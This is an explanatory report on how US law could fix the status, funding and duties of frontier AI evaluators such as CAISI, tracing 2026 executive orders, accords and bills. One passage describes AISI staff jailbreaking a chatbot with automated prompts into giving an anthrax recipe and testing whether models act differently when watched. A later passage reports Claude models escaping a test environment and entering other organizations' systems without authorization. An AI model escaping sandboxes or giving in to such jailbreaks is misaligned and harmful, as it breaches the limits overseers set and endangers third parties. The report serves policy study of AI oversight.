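# Statutory Designation of Frontier AI Oversight Bodies and Facilities

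## What a law can fix about an oversight body or facility

Statutory designation means specifying a public body, its host department, its duties or its place of work in an act of the legislature. Only another act can then change that provision. Legislatures use it for regulators, laboratories and waste repositories, and several are now debating it for the government offices that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

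Most of these offices began without a law establishing them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a summit in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce and lacks formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (June 2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

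Their main work is evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behavior before or after its release. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 describes how four experts at AISI in London asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem. Other staff measure how quickly models can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours, or study whether models behave differently when they detect a test.

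AISI's access to models depends on the companies' permission. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public. AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get access, and Anthropic could have refused it too. An evaluator's legal basis determines whether a company may refuse access and who can redirect or close the office.

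### The legal layers

An oversight body is least secure when it exists only by a minister's decision, because the next minister can rename, merge or close it. In June 2025, for example, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

An executive order, a written directive from the US president, survives a change of secretary and can bind several departments at once, but a later president can generally revoke it. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. An order therefore creates no new power over private companies. The White House order of June 2026 asked developers for early access to their models.

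A yearly budget line is an act of Congress, so no official can repeal it during the year it covers, which makes it harder to undo than an executive order. When the year ends, the money lapses unless Congress votes for it again or passes a stopgap measure, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes. At that point an opponent can end the funding by letting it lapse, which is easier than revoking an executive order.

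An enabling statute creates a body and gives it functions. Under the Constitution, a president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, according to congressional researchers quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*. Congress can and does change these statutes. The political scientist David Lewis notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost their separate identity in 1999, when the State Department took over their functions.

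A statute that also names a host or a site has the same legal rank as any other. It is harder to undo because it requires legislation for ordinary management decisions and gives the host's managers, the staff who moved there, and the local member of Congress something to lose.

A treaty also gives foreign governments a say, and both chambers of Congress accept it as authority for an appropriation. But its place at the top of the order is more secure between countries than within one. In American law a later statute can override a treaty, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote of Congress.

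### The parts of a designation

A bill can fix some features of a body and define others only loosely. A good example is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026.

Its section on CAISI first sets the center's name and host department. The Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" the center under that name within 60 days. This provision does not specify a bureau within the department, so the Secretary could argue for moving the center from one bureau to another. The choice of department also affects which other laws apply. For instance, the act that set up the Department of Energy calls for annual authorization of that department's appropriations, a requirement that would not apply to an evaluator in Commerce.

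A law can also assign duties ("shall") and powers ("may"). The draft lists 27 duties, from evaluating American and foreign AI systems to labeling synthetic content and listing priority occupations for training. It also requires the center to license independent verification organizations, the private auditors who would check developers' safety practices. Such a long list gives little guidance on priorities, so a director could assign most of the staff to content labels and a handful to weapons risks while still doing something under every heading. One of the center's powers is to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council without going through the Secretary.

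A statute can designate an oversight body without giving it access rights. Under the draft, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and the center would receive the auditors' reports. But the center would use public or "voluntarily provided" information for its own assessments of AI systems. The section on the center does not require developers to hand over unreleased models for testing.

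Under the draft, the Secretary appoints a director within three months of the center's creation. The draft sets no qualifications, term of office or grounds for dismissal. In American law the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove, so a Secretary who disliked a finding could replace the director immediately.

The draft does not name a place of work. A named building would have one procedural advantage, because the House rule against spending without prior authorization makes an exception for public works already in progress. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, reports that the House reads this exception narrowly. It covers tangible things such as a building, but only once work has begun (choosing or buying the site does not count), and it excludes scientific investigations. The exception would therefore cover a half-built laboratory but not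 the testing program inside it.

Last comes expiry. The whole section on the center would terminate three years after enactment, under what lawyers call a sunset clause.

### Authorization and appropriation

The draft also "authorizes" $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but this does not provide the money. In the United States, one law creates a program and another funds it. Saturno describes an authorization as any statutory provision that defines the government's authority to act. It can establish an agency, give it duties and set an amount for later spending. An appropriation lets the agency draw money from the Treasury, usually for one year. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, an official report for fiscal year 2021, classes an authorized amount as guidance to a future Congress. That Congress may provide less, or nothing, even if the authorizing act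 says "not less than".

The requirement that Congress authorize a program before funding it comes from congressional rules, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. In the House, a member can object from the floor to an appropriation that lacks an authorization, and the presiding officer can strike it out. The House can also waive the rule, and the Senate's version is looser. Once Congress enacts an appropriation, the agency may spend the money even if no authorization came first. The House also accepts a broad grant of authority to a parent agency as authorization. An evaluator can therefore have a budget without a statute of its own. CAISI, for example, has $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). Under House precedent, an executive order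 counts as an authorization only if it derives from a statute.

An authorization protects a body's funding from the objection that it is unauthorized. But the House treats any appropriation above the authorized amount as unauthorized, so a figure set too low can obstruct later funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a narrower Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law in June 2026. The bill provides $20 million a year. In July, Obernolte told a hearing that the real need was probably closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right number. If the bill became law at $20 million, a single member could object to a later appropriation of $100 million. Drafters who do not know the cost can use an older formula and authorize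 "such sums as are necessary".

Authorizing funds only for set years can backfire in the same way. The House accepts a permanent enabling statute as standing authority for appropriations, unless Congress has moved the program to periodic authorizations. Once it has, any appropriation made after an authorization lapses is open to objection. A permanent act with no funding clause can therefore protect a body better than one that authorizes funds for three years.

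If Congress doesn't fund a task that a statute requires, the agency is still legally obligated to perform it but may not use money meant for other purposes. Congress can also forbid spending on a named task. An evaluator could therefore have a statutory duty to test every frontier model but no lawful way to pay the testers.

Only the draft's fee provision would bring in money without a further vote. It would let the director charge large developers and the licensed auditors for the center's costs and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation". This would shield the center from a hostile appropriations committee, but it would also make part of the center's budget depend on the companies it examines.

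### One clause in three versions

Small differences in wording determine which of these protections a body gets. Suppose Congress wants an office to evaluate frontier models and considers three clauses. The first reads "There is established in the Department of Commerce a Center". The second reads "The Secretary of Commerce shall designate a center". The third keeps the first and adds "The Center shall be located at Oak Ridge National Laboratory", a Department of Energy site in Tennessee. The table shows who could make each later change, assuming the act otherwise contains only the duty to evaluate.

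| Later change | "There is established" | "Shall designate" | "Shall be located at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the director | Secretary alone | Secretary alone | Secretary alone |
| Move staff from biological to cyber testing | Secretary alone | Secretary alone | Secretary alone |
| Move the office to another city | Secretary alone | Secretary alone | New act |
| Give the task to another Commerce body | New act | Secretary alone | New act |
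| Transfer the task to the Department of Energy | New act | Unclear | New act |
| End the task altogether | New act | New act | New act |

The second version creates a permanent duty to have a center but does not protect any particular one. A Secretary could sideline a troublesome center without abolishing it by designating another, perhaps with three employees. The clause also leaves open whether the chosen center must belong to Commerce, which is the kind of question that ends up in court. If "may" replaced "shall", the Secretary would not have to designate a center at all. The Obernolte and Trahan draft falls between the first two versions. It would fix the center's name at enactment, but the center would not exist until the Secretary established it.

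The third version would require a Commerce Department office to operate at an Energy Department laboratory. Commerce would employ the evaluators, while Energy would control site access, security clearances and the computers. If the two departments could not work together, or if the laboratory's computers became unsuitable, the Secretary could not simply rent space elsewhere.

The first two rows of the table are the same in every column. No version protects the quality or direction of the work, and a designation that fixes only the name, host and place leaves both to whoever runs the department.

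### The case for fixing things in law

Obernolte himself argues for continuity. At a House hearing in January 2026, MeriTalk reported, he called it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, but said it should concentrate on technical standards, whereas Obernolte had just praised its model evaluations. They may want CAISI made permanent for different reasons, and they will have to settle that difference in the law's list of duties.

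A second argument for a statute is that it can help with hiring. Kratsios told the July hearing that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The draft would exempt CAISI's technical appointments from the usual pay rules, up to roughly the vice president's salary. A statute may also reassure candidates who want to know whether the office will exist in two years. But legal form is probably not the main factor in hiring. AISI was set up by a prime minister's announcement, without a statute, and built a staff of about 100 with £360 million of government money behind it. CAISI has had no statute either, and its budget is $10 million a year.

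The argument from access is stronger, because a minister can ask for a model but only a law can make refusal an offense. A law also lets the legislature oversee the evaluator. The draft would require a yearly report to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals, measures of success and staffing gaps.

Murray Horn, an economist who became Secretary to the New Zealand Treasury, developed a general theory of why legislators want such durability. The series editors' preface to his *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) sets it out. Legislators often collect their benefits from a law at once, while constituents must wait for theirs. Constituents who look ahead will offer little in return for a promise that the next legislature can cancel, so legislators make the promise worth more by protecting the agency against later legislative changes. Economists call this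 credible commitment, and Gary Hawke titled his review of the book *Binding successors*. In Horn's theory, legislators also guard themselves against an agency that acts against their interests.

The theory fits a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model. The draft promises that the center may not publish information a company shares unless the company consents, and that no government may use the information to regulate the activity it concerns. This promise is more believable in a statute than in a letter from a minister. But the three-year sunset weakens it, because the confidentiality rule would expire with the rest of the section, which has no saving clause for information already shared. Other protections, such as the one for trade secrets, would remain.

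Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat an agency's structure and process as an agreement legislators and the president make in advance to limit how far each can later pull the agency off course. Their 1987 article, quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, argues that rules forcing an agency to collect and publish information make the threat of sanctions more effective. Constituents and courts take on some of the burden of enforcement, and groups with procedural rights can make it harder for the agency to adopt policies they oppose. As a small example, the draft requires the director to set fees through public notice and comment, so the companies that would pay can object first and sue afterwards.

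Procedural requirements do not always constrain an agency as their designers intend. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US public health insurance program, pays to physicians. In theory, notice and comment should have made the agency more responsive to the physicians the reform was meant to help, but the agency responded more to physicians who expected cuts. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

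### The case against

Mistakes in a statute remain until a legislature finds time to correct them. The Obernolte and Trahan draft already contains some. It requires the director to consult other agencies on the evaluations "under paragraph (1)(C)", but that paragraph covers international standards, and the evaluations are in (1)(B). It also defines "foreign adversary" for a subsection that uses "foreign competitor" throughout. Such errors are harmless in a discussion draft. If they were enacted, a court might interpret the law as intended despite them, but no official could correct the text.

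Even well-drafted definitions become outdated. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer that learns to get more capability from less computing can train a model that falls below this threshold but is more dangerous than those above it, and the definition itself gives nobody the power to adjust the figure.

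If an act names a facility's site, Congress has to amend the act before the facility can move. The site also attracts contractors, employees and local politicians who will defend it whether or not the work still belongs there. If the evaluators later need to work beside an intelligence agency or a larger computer, these groups can press Congress to reject the amendment.

Terry Moe's 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* makes the most pessimistic case. In passages quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, Moe argues that American agencies are not designed to be effective, because interest groups fight over their structure. The group that wins an agency knows it may lose power later, so it asks for rigid mandates, few political appointees and a "safe location in the scheme of government", some of which it would never choose on technical grounds. The losing group also helps draft the law,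 since the winners usually need a compromise. "Opponents want structures that work against effective performance," Moe writes, such as openings for political direction, rights to appeal and delay, and demands that the agency justify its decisions with formal assessments. Presidents then add structures of their own. Moe traces the pattern through the agencies for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment, and argues that the choices made when an agency is founded normally last longest.

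Several terms of the CAISI draft look like what Moe would expect from opponents, such as the reliance on voluntary information, the ban on regulatory use of what companies share, and the early expiry date. Each also has an innocent explanation. Companies may not share anything without a ban on regulatory use, and an expiry date is a sensible precaution for a body whose subject changes every few months. The text alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and an evaluator would have to work within those terms either way.

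## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation without a statute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a vote in Congress. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Three years later, under a president of the other party, the office still tests frontier models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But officials have rewritten its mission and pushed out a director after four days. In June 2026 the president put other agencies in charge of deciding which models the government should get early access to.

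### A new name and a new mission

The institute could not require developers to hand over their models, so its testing depended on agreements with them. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026).

Donald Trump could have closed the institute when he returned to office in January 2025, because only executive decisions kept it open. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept it and in June removed "safety" from its name. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", while other officials described a shift toward innovation and standards, MeriTalk reports. A month later the president, in his AI Action Plan, instructed CAISI to lead the government's assessments of models for national security. Although the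 center's public mission was now built around standards, its main work changed little, and it continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

In autumn 2025 the center published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones, and considered what the results might mean for national security. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so the center did not need the company's permission to test them. The subject suited an administration that describes AI as a race with China, though a safety institute could reasonably have run the same comparison. A change of mission probably affects which models an evaluator chooses and which findings it publishes more than how it runs a test.

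In spring 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the center's director, moving across the country and giving up Anthropic equity to take the job. Officials pushed Burns out four days later. The Washington Post reported that the White House was worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. Chris Fall took over. A statute would have prevented this only if it had given the director a fixed term or limited the grounds for dismissal. Without such a clause, outside experts considering the job have to weigh the risk of being removed the same way.

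CAISI continued to work with Anthropic despite the company's dispute with the Trump administration. On February 27, 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would label the company a supply-chain risk. In an analysis for Congress, Laurie Harris and Clare Cho trace the dispute to limits that Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). By early May, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their testing agreements with CAISI, which added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5.

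NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the center tests models before and after release under these agreements. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Lutnick had also designated it as the industry's main government contact for testing.

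### A small budget

CAISI has done this work with little money. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. That wording sets no minimum, so NIST could spend less on CAISI and move the difference to other permitted work without a vote in Congress. The spending package for that year included $30 million, three times the most CAISI could receive, for a pilot that gives researchers access to computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

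The center's budget probably limits it more than its legal status does. A law that made CAISI permanent at $10 million a year would protect the office but would not let it test many more models. Developers keep releasing new models, and each new version may need its own evaluation.

### The June 2 order

Four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had shelved an earlier version in May. CAISI had already been testing frontier models before deployment for more than a year under the same administration, although the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

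The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the main jobs to three other bodies: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

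The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government then choose those partners together. A public release may follow much later.

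The order gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and never mentions CAISI. Less than a year earlier, the AI Action Plan had given the center the lead on national security assessments. Trump could make both assignments without Congress, and he did not have to withdraw the first to make the second.

The NSA is a reasonable choice because it has the clearances and hacking expertise, and because a public list of the cyber tests would help attackers. The order is also narrower than CAISI's program, since its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order, and CAISI's agreements would be the main federal route for testing that model.

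But the arrangement leaves the NSA to check its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, suggests that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory should assess the evaluations, since they already hold defense contracts and do not depend on developers' money. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not specify. This would add time to a process that has only 30 days, though Liu considers the delay manageable.

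The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using the section as their authority for a licensing system, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law, and a separate clause preserves all of departments' existing powers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* interprets the disclaimer more broadly, as ruling out the "FDA for AI" to which some officials had earlier compared the plan, after the agency that approves new drugs. A further clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue for breach of the disclaimer.

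### Whether a release needs approval

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department reportedly used one of those other powers to impose export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, days after their launch. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It lifted the controls on June 30.

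On the same Friday, June 26, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company was complying with a request but objected to it. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks.

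In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies. Both statements appear in a reposted copy of the CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), and both may be accurate if the government controls the list of customers but leaves the release date to the developer.

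The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Adam Conner asked in the legal publication Lawfare which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second question matters to Britain's institute because it relies on companies' permission to access their models.

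Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, takes a similar view. It compares three bills to regulate frontier models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release, and the article describes it as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

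The description is fair for June 2026, when two of the leading developers could not offer their newest models to the customers they wanted until officials agreed. The evidence for a standing requirement is weaker. The export controls lasted 18 days, OpenAI treated its own limits as temporary, and the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers now need the government's approval or only have to wait for the tests to end.

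Still, a developer planning a launch has to consider the consequences of declining to take part. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, cites the remark to argue that the executive can punish AI companies while no statute limits its reasons or makes it publish them. Cato worries that a later administration could use the same methods against a model whose answers it considered politically biased. A formal license would in some ways be a lighter burden, because developers now face something like a license without the criteria, deadline and right of appeal that a licensing law usually provides.

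The courts offer some protection. Anthropic sued over the government's other measures against it, and Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court upheld another designation, which lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. But such lawsuits take months, and a developer can lose most of a new model's commercial value in that time.

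### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies committed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

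The first layer includes a promise to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text, in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves, which is close to the work that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted CAISI to concentrate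 on. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers that had agreements with the center in May.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy, in a post on his social network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none of them is from Commerce. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but told reporters that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including whether it would review the most advanced models, MeriTalk reported.

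A body that begins with a post is even easier to undo than one that begins with an executive order, but it can start quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 16 the Force was working on a 120-day clock and had told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Congress has spent much longer on bills to establish CAISI in law and has passed none of them.

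On December 3, members of the Force met the companies and settled some dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), is less firm about the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the end of January.

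The statement sets no penalty for missing a date. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no public body licenses the auditors or has a right to read their reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, argued in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers, MeriTalk reported. An auditor can check whether a company's monitoring works as described, but would struggle to judge whether a model could help break into a power grid if the relevant test is classified.

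### What the center still does

CAISI remains open, and its agreements with the five developers still cover a wider range of dangers than the NSA's process. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also lists duties outside frontier testing, including an initiative on standards for AI agents, a partnership on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and work with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate program that NIST, CAISI's host, launched in July to grade models in selected areas on exclusive test data. Exclusive data is useful because a model can score well on a public test if the questions were in its training data.

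Several tasks that a national evaluator might expect to have are now in other hands.

| Task | Who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | CAISI | Voluntary agreements |
| Standards for AI agents | CAISI | Department's direction |
| Classified cyber benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA | June 2 order |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | NSA director | June 2 order |
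| Coordinating repairs of software flaws | Clearinghouse formed by Treasury | June 2 order |
| Choosing who gets early access | Developers with federal officials | Unpublished framework |
| Telling developers to report incidents | Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement |
| Checking developers' internal controls | Auditors hired by the developers | White House accord |

CAISI may well contribute to some of these, because its staff know the models and the Treasury has little experience of testing AI. But it would do so at another agency's invitation, and its findings do not determine whether a model is covered or who may use it.

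### What an order can rename

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The order is minor, but it illustrates the difference between what a president can change alone and what only Congress can change.

Under the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents". Existing regulations, contracts and grants may keep the old term. The order could not change the term in statutes or redefine it. "Super Intelligence" has the meaning that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code gives "artificial intelligence", until a later presidential action consistent with the law, or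 an act of Congress, replaces that definition.

That broad definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. In official American usage, "superintelligence" now includes spam filters, although researchers normally use the word for a theoretical AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task.

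The president needs Congress to change the meaning as well as the word. The order therefore gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to send Trump proposed legislative language with a new definition and any needed amendments to other statutes. The proposal would have no legal effect until both chambers passed it.

CAISI, the government's main civilian office for testing AI, has no statute protecting its name or mission. Both are therefore easier to change than the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. A commerce secretary can replace "AI" with "SI" in the office's title as freely as Lutnick removed "safety".

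### Survival and control

Supporters of the informal arrangement can point out that the center still exists. Had Congress created an "AI Safety Institute" by statute in 2023, Lutnick would have inherited a title, and perhaps a list of duties, that his administration disliked and he could not change. He might have left the posts empty or asked Congress to end the funding. Instead, he easily changed the name, kept most of the functions and renegotiated the agreements to suit the new priorities. Obernolte told the January hearing that the center had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

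The same freedom allowed officials to change the center's purpose without a vote or a public hearing, and the next secretary can do so again. This matters to developers as well as staff, because a company that agrees to share a model with an office devoted to measurement has no assurance that the office will keep the same aims for a year or the same director for even a week.

A statute would have prevented only some of this. It could have set the center's name in law, and a clear duty to test for biological or chemical risks would have bound Lutnick in 2025. It would not have increased the budget by itself or saved Burns's job. A general duty to evaluate models would not have kept Trump from giving the NSA a parallel task in June 2026. To prevent that, Congress would have had to give CAISI specifically the authority to decide which models are dangerous, and it might reasonably have preferred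 the NSA for classified cyber work.

The center's survival is therefore weaker evidence for flexibility than it seems. The administration kept CAISI when testing was cheap and had little effect on a company's sales. When officials became alarmed about Mythos in 2026 and wanted tests that could affect who received a model, they gave other agencies the central role in the new process.

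## The bills in Congress that would establish a federal AI evaluator

CAISI has had supporters in both parties since 2024, and committees in both chambers have approved bills to write it into law, but Congress has enacted none of them. The center itself has drawn little opposition, but members have disagreed about its budget, its host department, whether it should regulate as well as test, and, most of all, the state AI laws that some of the bills would override.

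### The Senate's first attempt

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), John Hickenlooper (D-Colo.), Todd Young (R-Ind.) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) introduced a new version on February 26, 2026, according to MeriTalk.

Their bill would keep the center at NIST, which would write voluntary standards, set up teams to attack and defend AI systems in exercises, and work on ways to detect synthetic content. Science agencies would release at least 20 curated datasets, and the government could hire technical experts more easily. The bill would ask little of developers, and no company would have to submit a model for testing. That probably made the bill easy to approve in committee, but it also meant no powerful group needed it badly enough to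 push for a full Senate vote.

### A regulator in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sponsor a bill to preempt state AI laws, meaning federal law would displace them. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, and gave its hacking abilities as her reason. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes their Great American AI Act as a trade in which Obernolte accepted new federal duties for developers and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

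The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* places the center in the Department of Commerce without mentioning NIST. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, takes this to mean that the center would have left NIST, which does not regulate anyone, and gained a "quasi-regulatory" role. Under the draft, the center would have licensed the private auditors, written rules on their conflicts of interest, and set minimum requirements for their audits. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would have been 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life were at immediate risk. A company that broke the transparency rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

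Bullock thinks the power to write rules is the draft's main advantage over state law. Illinois will require audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its statute gives no agency explicit authority to define them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. California requires developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI complies with a short, general one. Under the federal draft, Commerce could set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

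He also argues that the government should start early, because an agency cannot learn to regulate a complex technology in a few months. If AI becomes a serious danger to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the staff and authority to respond, and an existing regulator, even a weak one, would be more useful than a strong one that Congress still had to create.

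Under the draft, the center could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. It is less clear what would happen if a developer ignored an auditor's finding that its precautions were inadequate. Bullock also doubts that Howard Lutnick, who would oversee the center as commerce secretary, regards AI safety as a priority.

Making the center a regulator could also affect its testing. Companies now give it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If the center had power over their auditors, it could require companies to share more information, but they might volunteer less. The draft's ban on using voluntarily shared information for regulation would help, but the same director would still run both testing and regulation.

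### Why preemption cost the center support

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The preemption in the June 2026 draft was much narrower. For three years, it would have barred states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI.

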